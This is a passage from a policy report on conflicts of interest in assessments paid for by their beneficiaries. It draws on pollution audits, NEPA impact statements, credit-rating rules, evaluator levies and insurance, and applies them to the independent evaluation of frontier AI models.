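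Better records of who paid for each evaluation would help show whether payment changes the findings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each published score by whether the developer, a third party or both together reported it. Those labels would not show who paid, so a study that a developer commissioned from an outside firm could look the same as one that a charity funded. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) also sorts evaluations by who carried them out. Of the 248 sources it examined that appeared after a model's release, 211 came entirely from third parties, but the count does not show how many of those had developer funding.

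A randomised trial like the one in Gujarat would be difficult to run on frontier models. Researchers would need about 200 independent assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misleading reports from 20% to 10%. Detecting an effect as large as Gujarat's, a fall from 29% to 5%, would take only about 35 per group, but even that would require a good deal of cooperation from a few companies.

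### Whether reputation is enough

The main argument against strict independence rules is that assessors have their own reasons to be accurate. Few clients will pay for reports that nobody believes, so a firm that hopes to stay in business should protect its reputation even when the beneficiary pays. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* presents a theoretical model in which reputation keeps credit ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay for them. The paper attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' reliance on them than to who pays.

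*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests this argument in Gujarat by measuring the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, though the shortfall was statistically significant for only seven. The best firms were unbiased, and the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations.

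The accurate firms seem to have done reasonably well. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients incurred 22% fewer costly penalties. The difference in fees could be due to chance because there were so few firms. Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired trusted auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

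Reputation therefore has value even in a thoroughly corrupt market. It helped some honest auditors find clean clients, but it did not stop dirty plants from hiring other auditors, and auditors in this market still falsely passed 29% of readings.

Reputation also works only when readers mind being misled. Bond investors lose money when a rating is wrong, and in the experiment with investor-paid raters, the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. In Norwood, a study that satisfied the code was valuable to the developer whether or not anyone found it convincing. This is close to the theoretical paper's point about regulators, and it suggests that reputation will work poorly wherever the law attaches a benefit to a favourable finding.

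The other good argument for letting beneficiaries pay is that they can afford better work. Cochrane's figures on blinding support this, and bond issuers may also share private information with the agencies they hire. But the argument does not always hold. Plants in Gujarat paid less than a proper audit cost, and a client who wants only a certificate has no reason to pay for careful measurement.

### One-off studies and markets with few clients

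Consultants who write blight reports usually sell more than one, even though a developer may buy only one. AKRF, for example, worked on both Manhattanville and Atlantic Yards. An assessor can profit from a reputation for being accommodating even if the present client never returns. Duflo and colleagues describe the incentive in Gujarat this way.

The inspection of buildings is the part of a blight study that most resembles a pollution audit. A second team can recheck a random sample of lots within days, and the inspectors will know this in advance. Nobody can check the forecast this way. The drug research is more relevant to the forecast because it shows how a conclusion can go beyond the results it is based on. In Norwood, the KKG principal's testimony exposed such a gap, but only after the owners had gone to court.

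Selective publication probably matters less when a beneficiary commissions a single study and is legally required to file it. It could matter a great deal if a developer can drop a consultant after a discouraging draft and hire another.

AI assessors work in a market quite unlike Gujarat's, where dozens of audit firms served hundreds of plants. A specialised assessor with only a handful of possible clients may find it much harder to survive losing one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in concentrated markets, meaning those with few auditors, though they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough. A market with few clients would probably have the opposite effect, because each client would have more power over the assessor.

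Random assignment would also achieve less with few assessors, since a developer would soon get the same ones again. Back-checks should carry over better, because a second assessor can repeat a random sample of tests on a single model, and the method works without hundreds of companies. The model must stay the same between the two tests, so the developer would have to keep the tested version and its surrounding software available until the second assessor had finished.

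## Environmental impact studies prepared by the applicant

Since the 1970s, American environmental law has moved from keeping applicants away from the final study to requiring federal agencies to let them write it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major project before building, funding or permitting it. If the project will have a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect", the agency must produce an environmental impact statement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

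An impact statement is mostly a forecast. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) require it to cover the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms, the reasonable alternatives (including doing nothing), the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. If the effects are probably minor, or their size is unknown, the agency usually writes a shorter environmental assessment, which may conclude that a full statement is unnecessary.

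NEPA does not forbid agencies to approve harmful projects, such as a mine expected to ruin a stream. The applicant still benefits from a forecast of little harm, because it gives opponents less evidence to use against the project and may spare the applicant a full environmental impact statement.

A company that wants a permit usually pays for the environmental impact study, because its project makes the study necessary and the agency would otherwise have to spend public money or make the company wait. Under a common arrangement called a third-party contract, the agency chooses and directs a consultant, and the applicant pays. For decades, the federal rules focused on who chose the consultant and who wrote the document, and did not regulate the payment.

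### The transmission line in Greene County

The Power Authority of the State of New York wanted to run a high-voltage line through the Durham Valley, clearing a strip about 35 miles long and 150 feet wide. The Federal Power Commission, which had to approve the line, required applicants to write their own impact statements. The Authority's statement began by asserting that the line would have no significant adverse impact. The Commission checked the statement's form, sent it to other agencies for comment and scheduled a hearing, but did not plan to issue its own statement until its final decision.

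In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the Commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by substituting the applicant's environmental impact statement for its own. Judge Kaufman, who wrote the opinion, thought an applicant's statement was likely to rest on "self-serving assumptions".

The Commission argued that its staff had done field research and would testify about it. Kaufman replied that scattered testimony could not replace a single analysis that everyone could challenge. He added that opponents generally lacked the money and expertise to supply one, and that alternatives might be overlooked if the discussion started from the applicant's version. He ordered the staff to write a statement before the hearing examiner reached an initial decision, and to let the opponents cross-examine witnesses about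 it.

The ruling still allowed the Commission to use the Authority's statement to consult other agencies. The court also refused to make the Authority or the Commission pay the opponents' costs, so the imbalance in resources remained. The Authority was a public body, which suggests that an applicant may write a self-serving study even when it has no shareholders.

Congress soon amended NEPA to give state agencies more freedom to prepare impact statements. According to a Ford-era document in the Ford Library, courts and Congress had "made too much of the question of who actually prepares an impact statement", when the important question was whether the statement was adequate. That is a fair point, and the careful company-funded study in Paulsboro supports it. But a judge or an official can assess adequacy only by noticing what the author left out, which is hard for anyone who has not studied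 the site. A judge on the Second Circuit, which had decided the Greene County case, later argued in a partial dissent that Congress had never meant to give up substantial federal control.

### "No financial or other interest"

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, issued regulations that required every federal agency to write its impact statements itself or select the contractor who did. Under the rule, as preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the contractor was to be "chosen solely by the lead agency", or by that agency together with other agencies involved, "to avoid any conflict of interest". The contractor also had to sign a statement that it had "no financial or other interest in the outcome of the project".

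CEQ read "interest" broadly, as any benefit the firm knew of except a better professional reputation. This included a promise of later design or construction work and any gain to the firm's other clients, such as a shopping centre that would profit from a new highway. AKRF, which was working for Columbia when it studied Manhattanville, could hardly have signed a statement that it had no such interest. But a firm with no promise of future work could sign, and then bid for work on the project once the agency had approved it.

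Hansen, Wolff and McCold, writing as practitioners, said the rule was meant to keep statements defensible, credible to the public and free of self-serving bias. It effectively limited the applicant's influence over the contractor but did less to limit the agency's, because an agency that favoured a project also chose the firm that studied it.

The rule also had a large gap, because it covered only full impact statements. Applicants could already write the shorter environmental assessments, provided that the agency made its own evaluation and took responsibility for the content. These assessments helped decide whether a full statement was needed, and so whether the stricter rule applied.

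### Letting the applicant write the statement

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality removed the distinction between the two documents, allowing an agency to direct an applicant to prepare either one "under the supervision of the agency". The author still had to submit a disclosure statement, but instead of declaring no interest in the outcome, the author now had to specify "any financial or other interest in the outcome of the action". This replaced a prohibition on such interests with a requirement to disclose them. The author could leave confidential business information out of the statement.

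CEQ first proposed to drop the disclosure requirement entirely but kept it after public comments, while acknowledging that most applicants would have a financial interest. It justified the change by citing efficiency and the agency's continuing responsibility for the document. Disclosure is not much use when the applicant is the author, since a mining company's interest in its own mine is obvious, but it is more useful for a contractor, whose other clients may be unknown to the agency.

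The agency still had to guide the author, take part in the preparation and evaluate the result independently. It also had to name its evaluators and have enough expertise to judge work others did for it. CEQ meant agencies to verify acceptable work without redoing it, which saves money but makes the quality of the verification very important.

In 2023, Congress went further and required agencies to "prescribe procedures to allow a project sponsor to prepare" an environmental assessment or impact statement. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must supervise the preparation, "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents. The subsection contains no rule on conflicts of interest or disclosure.

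| Rule | Who may write a full statement | Author's interest in the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 regulations | the agency, or a contractor it selects | the contractor must declare that it has none |
| 2020 regulations | also the applicant | the author must disclose it |
| 2023 statute | agencies must have procedures that let the sponsor write it | the subsection on sponsors is silent |
| Since April 2025 | as in the 2023 statute | depends on each agency's procedures |

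The same law introduced deadlines and page limits. An agency has two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an assessment, though it may extend either deadline after consulting the applicant. If the agency misses a deadline, the sponsor can go to court, and the judge must set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away. A statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices. The page limits make statements easier to read, but the assumptions that determine a forecast are likely to end up in an appendix.

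### The rules after CEQ withdrew its regulations

In 2024 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) tried to add safeguards to the new statute. According to its slides (CEQ, 2024), an agency that let applicants write statements had to review and approve the project's stated purpose and the alternatives. This requirement was sensible because a company that defines the purpose as "a quarry on this site" has already ruled out every other site, much as Columbia's definition of its own needs ruled out the community's plan in Manhattanville.

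The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) ended this safeguard by withdrawing the regulations with effect from 11 April 2025. A federal appeals court had held in November 2024 that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations (Venable, *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations*, 2026). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had told the Council to write them. The Council received more than 108,000 comments on the withdrawal, most of them form letters, and made it final in January 2026 without changes.

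The withdrawal ended the government-wide disclosure rule but left the 2023 statute in place. Most of the detail is now in each agency's own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out, so a contractor's duty to disclose its interests may depend on which agency issues the permit.

The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, moved most of its environmental review procedures into a handbook, which it can change more quickly than a regulation. But it kept its rules on documents prepared by applicants and contractors as binding regulations, to give them a "durable framework". The final version took effect on 24 February 2026. The Department of the Interior (2026) says the new procedures will speed up reviews and make them more transparent. In *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), WilmerHale expects applicant-prepared documents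 to become more attractive to sponsors who want to keep reviews on schedule.

The claim about transparency is doubtful. Interior's guidance makes publishing a draft impact statement optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that Interior requires a request for public comment only when it announces that it will prepare a statement, although its bureaus may ask for more and have continued to do so. At that stage the public can suggest what to study but cannot criticise the forecasts, because they have not been written. Interior has weakened this check at a bad time, since outside criticism of a draft matters more when the applicant is the author.

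Under the U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews* (2025), a sponsor can pay 125% of the expected cost of a review for a shorter deadline. An impact statement is then due within one year of the public notice that starts the process, and an assessment within 180 days of payment. Sponsors who write the document themselves can also use this option, and their fee covers the cost of supervising them and of any part the agency prepares.

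Suppose an impact statement costs $2 million to prepare and $400,000 to supervise (these numbers are invented). If the agency writes the statement, the sponsor pays a fee of $2.5 million. If the sponsor writes it, the sponsor pays its own consultants and a $500,000 supervision fee. The fee doesn't depend on the finding, and it could fund better supervision if the money reaches the officials who do it. But those officials have half the usual time to find out what the sponsor omitted.

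### When agency oversight cures a conflict

Applicants have kept their permits after most breaches of these rules. Courts have usually asked whether the agency did enough work of its own to make up for the breach.

In its first ruling in the Greene County dispute, the Second Circuit found a violation and ordered the Commission's staff to write their own statement, according to *Greene County Planning Bd. v. Federal Power Com'n*, the court's decision when the case returned in 1976. By then the staff had evaluated the need for the line and its effects, though they had relied on the Authority's computer studies and on routine data from power companies. The court accepted this, according to a summary by the legal database Syfert, so an agency could reach its own conclusion from the applicant's data. This is practical because few agencies can model a power grid from scratch, but an error in the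 applicant's model would pass into the agency's statement, as an error in AKRF's method could pass into the second study in Manhattanville.

Later courts applied similar reasoning to contractors. *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991) concerned the expansion of an airport in Toledo, Ohio. The aviation regulator had broken the 1978 rule, because the local port authority had in effect chosen the contractor and the contractor had never signed the no-interest statement. The appeals court ordered the regulator to obtain the statement and deal with any conflict it revealed, but let the study stand because it saw no sign that the breach had damaged the integrity of the process. In 1998 another appeals court, ruling on a road project in Aurora, Colorado, held that an agency's supervision could be enough to keep an impact statement valid even if the contractor had a conflict of interest.

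A missing signature is a poor reason to discard years of sound work. But this approach requires opponents to show what the conflict changed, which can be hard because a contractor may help an applicant most by leaving a question out of the study. The owners in Manhattanville lost in 2010 for much the same reason. Because a breach seldom had serious consequences, contractors and agencies also had less reason to follow the rule.

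Agency oversight should count as a remedy for the applicant's conflict of interest only if it could have changed the study's result. Evidence of this would include field measurements by agency staff, alternatives the agency added, or drafts it sent back with substantial corrections. A letter stating that officials reviewed and adopted the study is very weak evidence.

In May 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court made it even harder for opponents to challenge environmental reviews when it upheld the review of a planned railway in Utah in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions and called this a "course correction", as the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) notes with approval. The Court added that a flaw in an environmental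 impact statement does not necessarily require a judge to overturn the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

The case did not concern a contractor's independence, and the Court did not weaken the statute that requires the agency to evaluate a sponsor's document. A judge can still ask whether the evaluation took place and who did it, but will probably not examine how well it was done if the agency has a plausible record.

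Judicial deference also affects how applicants behave. When judges readily rejected weak impact statements, a sensible applicant wanted a thorough one, because losing in court could delay the project for years. This was a safeguard even when the applicant paid for everything. The Court complained, however, that agencies afraid of litigation were writing ever longer statements. With more deference, the statements may get shorter, but an applicant has less to lose from a careless or slanted one.

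### How accurate the forecasts are

Impact statements are easier to check than blight studies because, if the agency approves the project, someone can measure the noise, traffic or pollution and compare it with the forecast. But no one can test the prediction of what would have happened without the project, just as no one could on Edwards Road.

Few people compare the predictions in impact studies with what later happened, and NEPA does not generally require it. *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) compared numerical predictions with later monitoring data and put their average accuracy at 44%. Accuracy averaged 33% where the impact was worse than predicted, an error in the developer's favour, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder.

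That pattern could reflect bias in favour of developers, but it could also arise without bias, because unpleasant surprises, such as an unknown crack in the rock under a waste pond, can be very large, whereas an impact cannot fall much below zero. In Australia, developers normally prepare the statements, so the audit cannot show whether government agencies would have made better forecasts. A fair test would compare forecasts by applicants and by agencies for similar projects, with the same monitoring afterwards.

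*The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (Culhane, 1987) found that many forecasts in these statements were too vague to check properly. A prediction that a road will cause "some increase in noise" is almost impossible to refute, whereas a neighbour with a sound meter could test a prediction of "no more than 60 decibels at the nearest house in the first year". An agency that lets the applicant write the statement could at least require predictions this specific and make the applicant pay for the monitoring.

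### Independent review in the Netherlands

European Union law has always allowed the developer to be involved in the study. The developer submits the environmental report and must use competent experts to prepare it, and the authority that grants the permit must have access to enough expertise to examine it. These requirements are looser on authorship than the American rule of 1978.

The Netherlands adds a stricter review by an independent national commission for reports on large and complex projects. For each project, the commission assembles a panel of outside experts, excludes people with a stake in the project, and publishes its opinion on whether the report contains enough information for a decision. It can also advise on the scope before the developer starts work, when it is still easy to add an alternative. The permitting authority makes the decision and does not have to follow the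 commission's advice.

In the American system, the agency that evaluates the applicant's document also decides on the project, whereas the Dutch commission does not grant permits. The commission's experts still depend heavily on the applicant's data, so they are more likely to find gaps and weak reasoning than false measurements. Combining their review with a recheck of some field data would address both kinds of problem.

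### Delay and cost

An independent study can take longer because the agency has to find a contractor, who then has to learn about a site that the applicant's engineers already know. Judge Irving Kaufman accepted in 1972 that the law would cause delay, even for a power project that the Power Authority of the State of New York called vital. Delay can also harm the environment, for example when a late transmission line keeps an old coal plant running.

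Dropping some independence rules would save little time. A contractor can sign a no-interest statement in a few minutes, and an agency that keeps a list of approved firms can choose one in days. Letting the applicant write the whole environmental impact statement may save much more time, and an agency deciding whether to allow this should consider the size of the possible harm.

Suppose that using an independent author delays a project by four months, at $1 million a month, and cuts the chance of missing a serious harm from 15% to 5%. If the harm would cost $100 million, the independent author prevents an expected loss of $10 million for $4 million. If the harm would cost only $20 million, the expected saving is $2 million and the delay is not worth it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Still, this reasoning favors keeping applicants from writing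 the impact statement for a dam or a large mine, whose damage may be permanent, and accepting their drafts for a short road if agency staff re-measure a sample of the data.

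## Deciding who selects and who pays the assessor

Under the American environmental rules of 1978, the agency picked the consultant and the applicant usually paid. Each way of dividing these two tasks protects against a different problem.

| Arrangement | Incentive it removes | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beneficiary selects and pays | none | low | the assessor wants to be hired again |
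| A public body selects, the beneficiary pays | pleasing the beneficiary to win the next study | some delay, and staff to run the selection | the public body wants the project too |
| A levy pays, and a fund assigns assessors | also haggling over the fee | a new institution | the contributors gain control of the fund |
| Government staff do the work | the need for clients | public salaries for scarce experts | political pressure or lack of skill |
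| An insurer does the work | indifference to later losses | premiums | losses exceed the insurer's capital |

### Rotation of rating agencies in Europe

Letting the beneficiary choose the assessor is quick, and a developer often knows which firms understand its product. A regulator can allow this but limit how long the two may work together, as the EU did for credit ratings in 2013.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) gives two reasons for requiring issuers to rotate credit rating agencies. Agencies have an incentive to give favourable ratings to the issuers who hire them, and issuers hesitate to switch because investors may take a change of agency as a sign of trouble. The rule covers only re-securitisations. A securitisation is a bond repaid from a pool of loans, such as mortgages, and a re-securitisation is a bond repaid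 from a pool of those bonds. After four years, an agency must stop rating new re-securitisations of assets from the same originator. It can't resume until a period as long as its contract has passed, up to four years.

Legislators chose this market because it had performed badly since the financial crisis and because each deal is largely unique, so little knowledge is lost when a new agency takes over. They kept the rule narrow because a first rating costs more than monitoring an old one, and they exempted small agencies because these could not build a business if they had to keep giving up clients. Two mortgage industry bodies wanted the plan scrapped, arguing that it would make ratings more volatile and support agencies with no track record, according to GlobalCapital's *Scrap ratings rotation, ECBC tells European Commission*.

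In the earlier model of the false report, rotation reduces V, the value of future work, but only gradually. An agency in its first year still has three more years of fees to protect. Gujarat's similar three-year limit did not stop its pollution auditors from falsifying readings.

The EU's rotation rule has produced little evidence about whether rotation works. In 2016 the European Commission reported that nobody had yet applied the rule and that extending it would be premature, according to the text on EU Monitor. The rule covers re-securitisations, and EU law has generally banned new ones since 2019, as ESMA's *Article 8 Ban on resecuritisation* sets out.

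The Commission was more positive about a companion rule that requires issuers of securitisations to obtain two ratings. More agencies, including small ones, had begun rating these products. But the issuer still chooses both agencies, and if both want its repeat business, they may make the same mistake.

### The American rating board

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a board to assign rating agencies to securitisations, instead of letting issuers choose them. Before the crisis, the agencies had given most mortgage securities their top grade. They later downgraded 90% of those rated in 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade, according to *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015).

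The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* describes a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers. Investors would hold a majority of the seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. An issuer seeking a first rating would apply to the board, which would assign a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation. The board could not ask which agency the issuer preferred. The issuer would still pay, and an agency could decline a job if it explained why in writing. The board would review every agency at least once a year and could give more work to those with better records.

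This would have greatly weakened the link between a flattering rating and the next job, and the annual review might have made accuracy profitable. But Representative Barney Frank removed the amendment while the House and Senate were negotiating the final bill, because he thought its consequences were too uncertain. Instead, the law required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which allowed the SEC not to create one. Its staff compared three options in December 2012 and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 and has never set up the board.

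Two senior House Republicans among the opponents, Jeb Hensarling and Scott Garrett, wanted the SEC to finish removing references to credit ratings from its own rules before working on assignment. They wrote that starting with assignment would entrench the three largest agencies (Hamilton, 2013). Their worry was reasonable, because those agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on securitisations, and a board that insisted on experience would mostly have assigned the same three firms. Randazzo, of the libertarian Reason Foundation, called the system over-engineered and wanted rivals to challenge bad ratings publicly.

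A securitisation trade group complained that the board would replace the agencies' independent judgment with the government's. CEPR (2013), a left-leaning think tank, replied that the government already decided which agencies' ratings counted. That is true, but approving ten agencies gives officials much less power than choosing one for each deal.

At the roundtable, Reginald Imamura of the Structured Finance Industry Group warned that assignment might create a new conflict of interest, between the agencies and the board. He didn't elaborate, but Dyess thinks he probably meant that agencies would try to please the board. Dyess accepts this risk but still prefers the board, since a board that rewards accuracy gives agencies a better reason to be accurate. This argument is persuasive for bonds, because a board can count defaults. A board assigning AI assessors would have no comparable record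 of catastrophes, so it would need to judge the assessors by back-checks.

The amendment also left a serious gap by letting an issuer buy as many other ratings as it liked after receiving the assigned one. An agency that was strict when assigned might lose this extra work, so some of the old incentive to be lenient would have remained. An AI law could reduce the problem by requiring developers to give the public body every outside assessment of a model, including those they commissioned themselves.

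Public selection also fails if the selector wants a particular answer. In Manhattanville the state agency chose AKRF and Columbia paid, which resembles Franken's proposal, but the agency was promoting the campus. The rating board's investor majority was meant to avoid this problem by giving control to people who lose money when ratings are too high. AI has no obvious equivalent to those investors. Hospitals, power companies and banks that depend on secure software may come closest, but many of them are also the developers' customers.

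### A pooled levy

Even when a public body selects the assessor, a developer that pays the assessor directly can haggle over the fee or delay payment. A common fund prevents this. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund. It would choose, pay and rotate the assessors, and give them a protected way to report interference.

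Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the fund's initial money. This would get the fund started quickly, but the Forum's members are the companies being assessed. A company that disliked its assessment could stop contributing to a voluntary fund, and the fund's managers would know this when choosing the next assessor. A compulsory levy, fixed several years ahead, would be safer.

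Anthropic has accepted part of the idea. Its June 2026 policy framework would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's chief executive adds in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding. The concession is more credible because Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, though it can also afford them more easily than a smaller rival.

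A less drastic use of pooled money is a prize. The legal scholar Robert Rhee proposed taking a small share of the big rating agencies' revenue and paying it as a bonus to the most accurate. Dyess objects that an agency could ignore the bonus and earn more by giving issuers flattering ratings. The prize has to be worth more than the business an agency would lose by being honest, and the managers of an AI fund would find that amount hard to estimate.

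A rough budget indicates how large the levy would need to be. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits, is seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. Suppose the fund covers six companies that each release two major models a year, and each assessment takes ten people four months and uses $400,000 of computing, about the value of the model use that OpenAI gave METR for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Suppose also that a second assessor repeats a fifth of the work and that the fund spends $5 million a year on training.

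| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 40 person-years × $464,000 | $18.6 million |
| Computing | 12 assessments × $400,000 | $4.8 million |
| Back-checks | 20% of the two items above | $4.7 million |
| Training new assessors | fixed sum | $5.0 million |
| Administration | 10% of everything above | $3.3 million |
| Total | | $36.4 million |

If the six companies together spend $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, a levy of about 0.012% would cover this. A company spending $100 billion would pay $12 million. Koivula and Tlaie's rate would raise $150 million, about four times the amount needed. If each assessment took three times as many people, the total would rise to about $85 million, or 0.028% of spending.

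Finding the people would be harder. The budget is based on 48 full-time specialists, 40 for the main assessments and eight for the back-checks. That is more than three times the staff AVERI hopes to fund.

### Assessment by government staff

A government laboratory does not depend on developers for business, so it can report unfavorable results without losing income. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could run the tests itself if Congress funded it to do so.

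Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the main private alternative, answers this suggestion in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that adequate tests do not exist yet, and that a private market would attract the investment and talent to create them. This is a fair argument for private assessors but a weaker one against public ones, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, produced the simulated network attacks that OpenAI cites as an example of good testing.

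A better objection is that governments have their own interests. Norwood wanted tax revenue, and Cincinnati's own architect found deterioration in every building he studied. The European Commission made a similar point about public involvement in credit ratings, since rating agencies also rate governments' debt.

A dispute in mid-2026 shows how this could affect AI. Days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the federal government ordered the company to cut off access, citing national security. Anthropic denied that the technique at issue was dangerous and said rival models could do the same. According to Hadfield, the government had shown almost none of its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. If government staff do the testing, someone outside the government should be able to recheck the results, in confidence where necessary.

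### The argument over licensed private verifiers

Hadfield's alternative is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers or systems against a public standard. It builds on *Regulatory Markets*, in which Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe a market of private regulators supervised by the government. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned that into model legislation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs.

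Supporters think private specialists will understand the technology better than officials, and that competition will keep improving their methods. If a verifier does poor work, the government can revoke its licence.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers under these plans. A certifier with high standards could then lose business to one with lower standards.

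This objection doesn't weaken the argument from expertise, because a specialist knows as much about biological weapons or computer security whether a developer or a public body chose the firm. The argument from competition, however, depends on who the customer is. Dyess describes research from Harvard Business School on the growth of the rating agency Fitch, which gave issuers a third large firm to choose from. As Fitch's market share rose, bond ratings moved towards the top of the scale and became less informative about the interest that bonds paid. Something else may have contributed, but we would expect this result if agencies were competing to please issuers.

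Fathom concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk. It also criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditor without licensing or rules on financial independence. Fathom says on its website that it takes no money from corporations, but it has a stake in the success of a model it has promoted for years.

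The threat of revoking a verifier's licence works well when failures are frequent and visible. If a certified chatbot keeps giving teenagers dangerous advice, parents will complain and the regulator can act. When Fathom announced its support for the FRONTIER Act, it praised the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work does not hold up "in the field". But for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the first failure in the field could be a catastrophe, and revoking the licence could come too late to prevent it.

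The penalty is also a weak deterrent if poor work is unlikely to be detected. If a licence is worth $50 million and a verifier has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $500,000, while one assessment in the budget above brings in about $1.5 million for staff alone. Regular back-checks would make the penalty a much stronger deterrent because they could expose poor work before anyone was hurt.

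The IVO model does not require developers to choose their own verifiers. The government could set the standard, license several verifiers, assign one to each developer, and bill the developer. Developers could not pick the verifier that best understands their product, and verifiers would have less reason to work quickly or keep their fees low. Those drawbacks seem acceptable where the risk is catastrophic. Letting developers choose is more defensible for a voluntary certificate covering everyday harms, because buyers can learn which certificates are reliable.

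### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately and to demand precautions. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. A LawAI blog post adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains whenever it stops a fire from spreading, whereas a single homeowner has little reason to protect the neighbours.

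Insurers are not ready to do this for AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The think tank CSIS finds in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. Clients also fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

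These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI, but a frontier developer's insurer would face the same lack of information. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers need independent verification before they can cover frontier risks. If so, assessors would still be needed, but they would work for the insurer. That could help, since an insurer usually wants to know the true risk before it signs a policy. But the American life insurers that bought privately rated bonds had reason to want generous ratings even though their own money was at stake.

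The largest risks expose a deeper problem, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. If p is the annual chance of a disaster, D the damage and K the insurer's capital, then

insurer's expected loss = p × (D or K, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has $10 billion to pay claims. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

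If ten such insurers shared the policy and put all their capital behind it, the safeguard would save them $50 million, just enough to cover its cost. In practice, they need that capital for hurricanes and other claims. This problem doesn't arise with a smaller risk, such as a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The insurer would bear all of that damage, so it would require a $1 million safeguard that halves the risk.

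Liability law can reduce the insurer's exposure further, because an insurer does not have to pay for damage its client is not liable for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that AI developers are generally liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm.

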